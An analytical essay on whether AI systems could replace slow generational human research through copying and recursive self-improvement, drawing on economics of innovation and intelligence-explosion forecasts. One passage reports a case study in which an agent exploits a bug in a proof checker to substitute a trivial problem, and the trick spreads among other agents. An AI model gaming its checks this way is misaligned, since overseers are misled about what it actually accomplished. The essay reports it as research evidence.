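# Whether AI could replace generations of human learning with fast simulated research

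## How human research passes from one generation to the next

Human researchers form and test ideas about the world in careers that last a few decades. Each researcher starts out knowing nothing of the subject, spends years learning what earlier people found, adds something, trains a few successors and then retires or dies. This renewal of knowledge through new people, here called generational learning, is far quicker than biological evolution, which needs many lifetimes to change a species, but it is still slow. Some forecasters think that AI systems that copy, test and improve themselves could run the same process in software in months instead of decades. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, because AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Whether the forecasters are right depends a good deal on why the human process takes so long, and economists and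 sociologists have measured some of the causes.

### Training

The economist Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that knowledge in a person's head can't be transferred by contract the way a machine or other wealth can. People are born knowing almost nothing and take in information at a limited rate, so each new cohort has to reach the frontier of its field before it can extend it. Each discovery adds to what later cohorts must learn first, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

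The evidence comes from records of 2.9 million US patents from 1963 to 1999. The records contain no birth dates, so Jones looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a public birthday website and found ages for about 55,000 people. Among those who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, a slow increase that would add up to six or seven years in a century if it continued. Jones concedes that the inventors with known ages are not a random sample, but the trend appeared in all six broad classes of technology.

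Inventors also adapted by working in larger teams and specializing more. The average patent listed 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 by the end of the period. People who invented alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to change fields from one patent to the next. Jones illustrates the need for teams with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn the design into a working chip because neither of them knew how.

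Age at first invention hardly differs between fields, even though some have more to learn than others. It is about 29 in 31 of 36 technology categories, from furniture to nuclear and X-ray devices. Jones attributes this to people considering income when they choose careers. If one field demanded many more years of study for the same pay, newcomers would go elsewhere until the returns evened out. People in fields with more to learn therefore study for about as long as anyone else, but they master a smaller share of what their field requires and find colleagues to cover the rest. In Jones's model, an inventor who covers a third of the necessary knowledge needs two partners. Consistent with this model, drug patents list 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

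*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that innovators are productive over a shrinking span of their lives. Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations* reports that the age at which American biomedical researchers win their first grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main public funder, kept rising through 2020.

Jones thought that new technological opportunities might open up fast enough to make up for the longer time spent learning, or that a scientific revolution might simplify a field so that newcomers have less to learn. Better teaching would also help, though Jones suspected that physiology limits how fast one person can pass knowledge to another. A trained AI model looks like an obvious way around this limit of human brains because its owner can copy it whole.

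### Replacement

Training slows the arrival of new researchers, and another complaint is that older ones stay too long. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, which people usually shorten to "science advances one funeral at a time". For a long time, the evidence for this was poor. Researchers who checked whether established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices mostly found little sign that they do.

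In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied ordinary science rather than revolutions. They examined the small subfields around 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They defined each subfield by starting with a paper the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They then used a National Library of Medicine algorithm to find the papers closest to it in subject, based on keywords, titles and abstracts rather than citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 more around similar scientists who had not died, and measured how output changed after each death relative to the change over the same years around the living scientists.

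After the star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose by about 5 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The increase from non-collaborators was much larger among highly cited papers. Their papers in the top 1 percent by later citations rose by roughly 38 percent, while the number in the bottom half barely changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on a different literature.

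Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders waited until a star scientist died to enter the star's field because they preferred not to challenge a leading figure there. They found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep rivals out, and fewer than one in a hundred of the stars who died sat on an NIH review panel. Outsiders entered less, though, where the star's close collaborators were in a position to control funding or publication.

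This is about as clean as evidence on the subject gets, since the timing of deaths, especially sudden ones, does not depend on whether a field is ready for change. But it supports a narrower claim than Planck's remark. The people who moved in were outsiders, not necessarily young, and an 8.6 percent rise is too small to suggest that stars had been keeping most newcomers out. The fall among co-authors also matters, because it shows that a field loses something useful along with the obstacle when a star dies. All of the evidence comes from biomedicine, and the economists warn against applying it to pure mathematics or particle physics, where people organise their work quite differently.

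A study in *Science* in May 2026 examined how scientists' work changes as they age. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. In *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Steimer (2026) reports for the University of Chicago that the work a scientist cites gets older by about one month for each year of their career. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a lifetime typically came out two years before their own first publication. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier preprint by Cui, Wu and Evans, reports that the average age of references rises from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career, and that fields with more veterans take up new topics more slowly. Cui and colleagues say they cannot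 identify the cause, although ageing more often came before the slowdown than after it.

The *Science* team also makes a bigger claim. They distinguish novelty, which means linking ideas that nobody had linked before, from disruption, which means replacing old ideas with new ones, and they report that novelty rises over a career while disruption falls. Here the evidence gets shaky, because the measure of disruption is a count of citations. Take a paper and look at the later literature. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite it without citing its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The index is

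D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

The disruption index is based on the idea that a paper which makes its own sources unnecessary has displaced them. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 from just three later papers, two that cite it alone and one that cites it with its references. They also went back to the team's data and named countries that the published chart had left unlabelled. Iraq and Nigeria have the largest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 percent and 56 percent. China, one of the team's examples of a young and disruptive workforce, ranks 66th with 26.9 percent, and its scientists have about the same average career age as those of Iraq and Nigeria.

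Larrègue and Gingras are also unconvinced by the team's test of what happened when the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. American papers later cited older work than British ones, but the gap was about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999.

The same doubt about the disruption measure applies to related results. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive? (2026)*, an inventory of the literature, lists work by Kaltenberg and colleagues on 1.2 million US inventors, whose patents from their twenties scored about three standard deviations higher on disruption than those from their sixties and seventies. A large sample does not help if the measure is bad. The trend towards citing older papers seems reliable, because comparing the dates of cited papers requires no theory of what a citation means.

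Evans goes further and says that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas, but the preprint offers weak support for this. Cui and colleagues used a language-processing program to sort citations by purpose and counted every "contrast or compare" citation as criticism, though such citations may often just compare results.

Scientists do not all age alike. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* study, sorted scientists by how quickly they moved into new fields as they published more. Generalists late in their careers scored about as high on disruption as specialists at the start of theirs. This comparison uses the same index, so it needs the same caution. Lin and colleagues also found that generalists' favourite references are newer, a result that does not depend on the index. People can apparently renew their own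 ideas without older scientists having to die, though those who do so publish less and have become rarer over the past century.

### More effort for each advance

While careers were changing in these ways, the amount of research behind each step forward was growing. The best-known figure concerns computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that the familiar doubling of chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. (The Jones here is Charles Jones, also an economist.)

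Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, they estimate that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, which means research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growing at the same rate.

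| What researchers were improving | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | Diminishing returns, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| New drug molecules | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | not given |
| Heart disease survival, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | not given |

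There are exceptions. Research on cotton yields became slightly more productive on one of two measures. The productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Each clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one year by 2006.

The last column uses the economic term elasticity, which means the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If a laboratory takes on 1 percent more staff and gets 0.5 percent more results, the elasticity of results with respect to staff is 0.5. If that elasticity held at every scale, ten times the staff would produce only about three times the results, because 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.2.

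Bloom and colleagues use an elasticity to describe how quickly a field gets harder as it advances. Write A for the level of technology, Ȧ for the amount added each year, S for the number of researchers and α for a constant. Then

Ȧ/A = α · A^(−β) · S.

Each time A rises by 1 percent, research productivity falls by about β percent. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, productivity in the ordinary sense grew by about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is above 3. Diminishing returns are therefore much weaker for chips than for the economy as a whole. Research productivity still fell faster for chips because the industry kept adding researchers and chip density rose so much. β is a better guide to how far extra effort would advance a field than the yearly decline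 in research productivity.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a fair objection to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, questioning why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The benchmark matters for chips, where research became roughly 28 percent more productive each year if measured by transistors added per researcher instead of percentage growth. In the economy as a whole, output per researcher falls by either measure.

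The burden of knowledge may explain part of the decline. If researchers reach the frontier later and each covers less of it, a country needs more of them to make the same progress. Benjamin Jones built his model to produce that result, and in it the burden slows growth much as a shrinking stock of easy ideas would.

### The research cycle

A single research project runs in cycles, with time spent forming an idea, testing it, judging the result and passing on what was learned. A paper can go round the world in a day, but it has to reach somebody able to use it, and by Jones's figures it takes about 29 years to produce such a person.

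Suppose now that machines speed up some of these parts and leave others alone. Let fᵢ be the share of the original time that part i takes, and sᵢ the number of times faster it becomes. A part that took a share fᵢ now takes fᵢ/sᵢ. Adding up the parts gives the new length of the cycle as a fraction of the old one, and the total speed-up is the inverse of that:

speed-up = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ).

If thinking takes 40 percent of the time in a research cycle and becomes 100 times faster, while everything else stays the same, the new cycle takes 0.4/100 + 0.6 = 0.604 of the old time. Research then goes about 1.7 times faster. Making thinking infinitely fast would hardly improve on that, because the other 60 percent remains. Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

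If checking and spreading results also became a hundred times faster, but experiments, which we assume took 40 percent of the original time, did not speed up, research as a whole would be about 2.5 times faster. A tenfold speedup would also require experiments to run a little over four times faster.

These shares are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. A mathematician may run no experiments, while a team running a drug trial spends years waiting to see whether patients improve. The formula also assumes that the number of cycles is fixed and that the parts happen one after another. Better thinking could help researchers choose better experiments, so that a field needs fewer cycles, but the formula doesn't account for this.

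In some fields the experiment is itself a computer program, so how long it takes depends on the computing power available, or compute. Compute is counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second takes between eleven and twelve days to run a test that needs 10²¹. Ten such machines take a little over one day if the work divides evenly. The percentage by which research as a whole would speed up with 1 percent more compute is again an elasticity, and it can be well below one if researchers also need better ideas or more time to interpret results.

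The claim about months and decades is demanding, since doing thirty years of research in six months requires a 60-fold speed-up. By the formula, any work that can't be sped up must have taken less than a sixtieth of the original time, about 1.7 percent, even if everything else becomes instantaneous.

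## The case that machines could compress generations of learning

People who expect a speed-up of that size often put it as one sweeping claim, that machines will take over research and progress will then become very fast. The claim is easier to check as five premises:

1. Much of the calendar time of research goes on people learning and thinking.
2. A company can copy a trained AI model, so it pays for the model's education only once.
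3. Copies think faster than people, work in parallel and never rest.
4. Much of the work of varying ideas, testing them and keeping the best can happen in software.
5. Each improved system helps to build the next.

If the first four premises are true, research would become much faster and then stay at that speed. It could keep accelerating only through feedback from one system to the next. Most public argument is about that feedback, but someone who rejects the idea could still expect machines to do decades of learning in a few months.

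### One education, many copies

A machine workforce would remove the wait for new researchers, which lasts about 29 years by Jones's figures. A field could grow as soon as somebody found computers to run more copies of its AI researchers, instead of waiting for children to grow up, though copying would not shorten experiments.

Educating a million more researchers from age five to 29 would take a country 24 years and 24 million person-years of learning, plus the teachers' time. If their careers last 35 years, about 29,000 would then retire each year, and replacing them would keep nearly 700,000 people in training at any time.

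Now suppose that a company trains an AI model that does research as well as one of these people. Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and four tokens make about three words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every token and every parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers inside the model. Writing a token afterwards takes roughly two operations per parameter. If the company trains the model on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy writes r tokens a second, the size of the model cancels out. The computers that trained it can then run

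copies = 3D / (rT).

A set of computers that trains a model on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days could then run about 350,000 copies of it at 50 tokens a second each. Three such sets would run the million researchers a few months after training began.

A person who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 860,000 years to read the training text, so models learn far less efficiently than people do. But the company trains the model only once, and divided among a million copies, the reading time is less than a year each.

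All of these inputs are round guesses. Chips also do less useful arithmetic per second when a model is writing than when it is training, because they spend more time moving data, and the copies have to read as well as write. If these effects cut the number tenfold, one set of computers would still run 35,000 researchers. The estimate depends far more on the assumption that the model can do research that well.

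Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the same reasoning in *From AGI to ASI* to answer the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. The title refers to the step from AI about as capable as a person (AGI) to AI that outperforms large organisations of experts (ASI). The chip industry needed decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. They estimate that a company could multiply its artificial researchers by about 20 within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase usable computing power about tenfold a year, and at that rate an 18-fold increase takes a little over a year. They add that this covers only the thinking, and that the artificial researchers would still have to run experiments.

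*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an earlier estimate of faster growth. It estimates that the "AI population" grows about 25-fold a year, because the chips available for running models grow 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI copies did 1 percent as much research as people and then grew 25-fold a year, they would match human research effort in about 17 months. Both estimates extend recent trends, which may not last.

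Copying a model also copies its experience. When a scientist retires, colleagues keep the papers but lose most of the scientist's other knowledge. A model's owner can save its memory along with its program and later run as many copies as needed. Jones's burden of knowledge would still apply to the first copy, which has to learn everything, but not to later ones.

### How fast a copy thinks

Speaking speed is a rough measure of how fast people think. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. If they think in words at about the same pace, a model that writes 50 tokens a second, which is ordinary for a large commercial model, thinks 15 times as fast. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, about 4.4 times the 2,000 or so that a full-time researcher works. Multiplying the two gives about 66 years of a researcher's thinking per calendar year.

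However, models write a lot that a person would never need to think, including false starts and repeated checks. The table shows how much the answer changes if only one token in ten is useful, and how faster hardware would change it. Some smaller models already generate about 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips.

| Tokens per second | Research years per calendar year, every token useful | One token in ten useful |
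|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | 7 |
| 200 | 260 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 130 |

The conversion from words to thought is the least certain step, and it probably suits a historian better than a chemist who pictures molecules. Still, even at the lowest speed in the table, a single copy would do several years of human thinking each year. The speeds apply only to thinking, so in the earlier example, where thinking took 40 percent of a research cycle, they would make the whole cycle about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

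Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine something much faster in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a civilisation of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and others running at 10,000 times human speed, or about 33,000 tokens a second by the measure used here. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because those minds would have to wait for results, but they expect clever researchers to find ways to shorten the wait.

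The value of speed also depends on the quality of the mind being sped up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is only faster than a human one, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would matter mainly because they were better, and that most speculation wrongly concentrated on speed. This makes it risky to take the table at face value, because a model that cannot tell a promising idea from a dead end will mostly produce dead ends, even in 66 years of thinking.

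A company can also use extra chips to run more copies of an AI instead of faster ones. Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the research organisation Forethought, told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. Thousands or millions of AI copies at that level would far outnumber them.

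Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes a small real example of what extra labour can achieve. The AI company Anthropic gave agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents worked for more than 800 hours in total and came close to solving the problem. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had about ten times as much working time. People also chose the problem, so the result supports the claim about parallel work more than any claim that one agent thinks better than one researcher.

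### Trying things out in software

Vinge's main argument was that trial and error is faster in simulation than in the world itself. Most animals can adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, and Vinge described the world in that case as its own simulator. People can imagine the results of an action, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

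Simulated research works wherever the simulation is good enough. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself and training each new version on the results. The rules of chess are complete and the program can compute who won, so it never has to check anything outside the computer. Most sciences have no complete set of rules, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

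### The intelligence explosion

The idea that a machine could improve itself until it far surpassed people predates most AI technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

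Good expected electronic pulses to be about a million times faster than those in the brain, but thought the machine would probably also need to work in parallel, because a brain has billions of cells working at once. He expected people to teach the machine much as they teach a child, and to learn from it later. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the budget would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. Another answer is that a trained machine could be copied, which would avoid repeating the decades of education that each person needs.

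The forecasts that came with the idea did badly. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine that would educate itself "with fantastic speed" and reach genius level in a few months. Other researchers called the timetable wishful and said they needed 15 years. Vinge was more careful, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed that it might never come, for instance if single brain cells compute far more than people believed.

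Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), written during his online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, describes this feedback more exactly. It compares a bond whose owner spends the interest with one whose owner reinvests it. The total paid by the first grows in a straight line, y = mt, while the second follows dy/dt = my, which gives compound growth. An AI that rewrites its own methods would be like the owner who reinvests. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out quickly or to explode, which he called going "FOOM", because a steady middle course would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

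A reader of that essay objected that m can take any value, so the equation draws no line between slow and fast. The reader is right about the equation, since a savings account obeys it too. The version that Bloom and colleagues use for human research does have a line. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and S for the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number, so S rises in step with A and the equation becomes

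Ȧ/A = c · A^(1−β),

where c is a constant and β again says how quickly the field gets harder. If β is below 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising. At exactly 1 growth is steady, and above 1 it slows down. With the β of chip density, 0.2, the loop would run away, and with that of the whole economy, which is above 3, it would fizzle. Neither is a measurement of AI software, and the equation ignores experiments and every other input except researchers.

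Yudkowsky's two outcomes also leave out a middle case in which growth accelerates slowly. With β at 0.95, software would have to become about a million times more efficient before its growth rate doubled, and for a long time nobody could distinguish this from steady growth.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that most AIs would not take off. He used compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine, as an example of self-improvement that stops. A compiler can optimise itself and run faster afterwards, but it still produces the same output, so a second pass gains nothing.

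Some later confusion is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that some people use the term when AI gives any help in improving AI, while others keep it for strong feedback. AI clearly gives some help already. Genewein and colleagues divide this help into three kinds. AI can improve the design of the next system, leave behind data and tools for that system to learn from, or divide up work so that the time saved makes more AI possible.

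Successive models have become more capable. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) tracks the length of tasks that the best models complete in about half of attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, an increase of more than 1,400-fold. But companies also spent far more on chips over those years, so we cannot tell from this series how much of the improvement came from AI's own help.

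### Who makes the argument now

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most confident, think the need for experiments is a much weaker limit than most people suppose. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes a November 2026 video essay in which Patel, an interviewer, estimates that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement. Clark has direct knowledge of the technology, but he also has an interest in promoting his company.

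MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will likely drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there is a "pretty good chance" the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at any task done remotely by computer, probably in the early 2030s, but is uncertain how hard it will be to give such systems robots and factories.

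Cotra takes such speeds seriously mostly for historical reasons. Economic growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC to about 2 percent today, as more people had more ideas, and better ideas about farming fed more people. Machines that could make more machines might restart that loop without depending on human births. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra called it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AIs could survive and grow without any humans. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated this with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it may never happen.

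Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, accepts most of the premises but not the dramatic conclusion. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball predicted that within a year or two the leading laboratories would have effective workforces of tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them software. In November, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball complained that the discussion had become extreme and oversimplified, and distinguished the ordinary use of AI to improve AI from handing control of the process to machines.

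Genewein and colleagues make the most cautious claims. They say only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, and that self-improvement may fizzle out early. But they think it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make no noticeable difference. That is much easier to defend than a claim of ten thousand years of progress by 2050, and most of the reasoning about copies supports only the more cautious claim.

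### Whether copies would think alike

New people bring different knowledge to a field as well as more labor. The outsiders who entered a field after a star scientist's death, for example, drew on a different literature. But a million copies of one model were all trained on the same data. The critic Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that they will therefore converge, and compares a closed loop of such systems to a microphone placed too near its own speaker.

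Statistics gives an idea of how much this could cost. If n advisers judge the same question and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average opinion is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. For large n this is close to 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent minds when it comes to deciding which direction a field should take. The formula does not apply when copies divide up a job, such as checking a million different molecules, and there sameness does little harm.

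Salvaggio also describes a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished human papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up an experiment but took little notice of feedback and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed. This is evidence of poor judgement, but showing that the agents think alike would require comparing how they failed. The two problems would make each other worse, though, because a thousand copies that stick to one failing approach are hardly better than one.

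One reply is that AI models also have generations, and very short ones. *The Recursive Loop*, an online book chapter, lists four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and February 2026. An old model has no reputation to protect, and its owner can retire it quickly. But a new model is trained on much the same text as the last one, and often on the last one's output, so it is probably more like a professor's own student than an outsider from another field.

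Another reply is that copies of a model can be assigned opposing views. Mathematicians sometimes spend years trying to prove a statement, then disprove it quickly once they try the opposite. A laboratory could tell a thousand copies that a conjecture is true and another thousand that it is false, then have each group attack the other's results. It could also train a model only on texts written before a scientific dispute was settled, so that the model wouldn't know which theory won, provided no later knowledge leaked in.

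Instructions take little effort to give, but they probably leave most of the shared habits in place. Separate training changes more of those habits but gives up part of the efficiency of copying. That loss may be acceptable, since a hundred separately trained models with ten thousand copies each would still supply a million researchers for a hundred training runs. Models of different designs also cannot share what they learn directly, as copies with the same internal structure can by averaging the changes that learning makes to their parameters. A laboratory that wanted more variety in its researchers' thinking would therefore have to pass on knowledge somewhat more slowly.

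Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a group built from one language model can benefit from variety as human groups do. They report a case study with evidence on both sides. Agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures, and one of them found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, as Salvaggio would expect. But agents in the same situation did not all behave alike. Some denounced the trick, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

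The human evidence also leaves it unclear how much variety research needs. Azoulay and colleagues measured a rise in outsiders' output that is tiny compared with the speeds in the table above, but those outsiders came from a scientific world already full of different people. Nobody has measured what happens to a field with no outsiders.

Every copy could also share a deeper limitation. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, argues that systems trained on human writing may only recombine concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton would ever reason its way to general relativity. They also list a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among AI's recent results, so relying on human concepts has not stopped models from answering hard questions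 that people had posed. Inventing the concepts needed to pose new questions is a different ability. Training a model only on old texts could test for it, although far less text survives from before Newton than models now need for training.

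## The case that research would still take its time

Few skeptics of runaway AI progress now deny that AI helps to build AI. Some expect friction to offset enough of each improvement to keep progress roughly steady. Others accept that machines may soon think very fast, but expect laboratories, factories and institutions to limit the speed of most research. A person can hold either view without the other, because friction inside AI companies would slow the improvement of AI itself, while delays in the outside world would hold up the medicines and machines that people hope AI will invent.

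### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, named the friction argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026. ("Lossy" normally describes file compression that discards some detail.) In his view, runaway improvement requires models that can build their successors, improvements that get bigger each time, and a process that doesn't lose efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to weaken all three, so that in hindsight progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve. The forecast is hard to score because he doesn't say which measure of progress should follow the line.

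The first source of friction Lambert names is that machines can automate only a narrow part of AI research. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a tool called autoresearch that lets agents run their own training experiments to reduce a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text. But lowering the loss does not always make a model more useful to people. To finish a leading model, researchers have to improve many abilities at once without weakening others, and Lambert thinks over 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Some gains also come from luck. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier version of the argument from April 2025, Lambert recalls that a small set of artificial exercises in following instructions also made a model better at mathematics, which nobody had intended.

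A reader who expects a fast takeoff replied that Lambert's 2025 essay misses the point. The forecasters Lambert criticises assume AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts, and they already allow about five years of ordinary human work to get there from AI that is superhuman only at coding. I think the reply rebuts any claim that machines can't, in principle, do messy research, but it doesn't show that five years is enough.

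In a 2025 essay, Lambert also saw no sign that language models would far surpass people in a narrow field, as game-playing programs had. That now looks wrong in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents have since solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) offers an explanation that still supports part of Lambert's case. Computers can check a formal proof or a chess game almost perfectly and generate endless practice material, so AI becomes superhuman in those fields first. Much of AI research has no such check. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his view that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, because persistence turns up many easy gains.

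Naam reports that, according to OpenAI's internal records, its models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, they would finish about 5 percent of five-hour jobs made up of twenty 15-minute steps, if any failure ruined the job. The real figure should be higher because agents can often notice a mistake and try again. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed tasks of about three hours on METR's coding benchmark 80 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models reached that rate only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. Naam estimates that the whole feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

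### Too many agents

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is crowding, meaning that each extra agent adds less as their number grows. A researcher with three or four agents gets far more done than one with none, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. An AI manager could come up with the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to reach the same limit soon, especially if the agents tend to propose similar solutions.

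In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds clear evidence that extra agents finish many jobs sooner, but much less evidence that they solve harder problems. The best experiments with larger teams suggest that each tenfold increase in agents brings a small gain, no larger than the last. At OpenAI, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, an elasticity of about 0.1. That figure doesn't measure whether the experiments got better, and some of them may have been waiting for chips.

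People who expect an explosion assume much higher returns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a model in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

The equation for self-improving software shows how much depends on this. It assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Suppose instead that research rises as S^λ, where S is the number of AI researchers and λ is the elasticity. The equation then becomes

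Ȧ/A = c · A^(λ−β),

and growth accelerates only if β, which measures how quickly the field gets harder, is smaller than λ. With λ at 0.1, even the low β of chip density, 0.2, would make the loop slow down.

However, Bloom and colleagues got 0.2 by assuming that human researchers don't crowd one another. If they do, crowding caused part of the fall in their productivity, and the true β is lower. If λ were 0.1 for people as well, β for chips would be only 0.02, and the loop would still accelerate, though slowly. On the chip figures, then, crowding stops the loop only if λ for AI copies is less than a fifth of λ for people. It might be that low if the copies think alike, but nobody has made the comparison.

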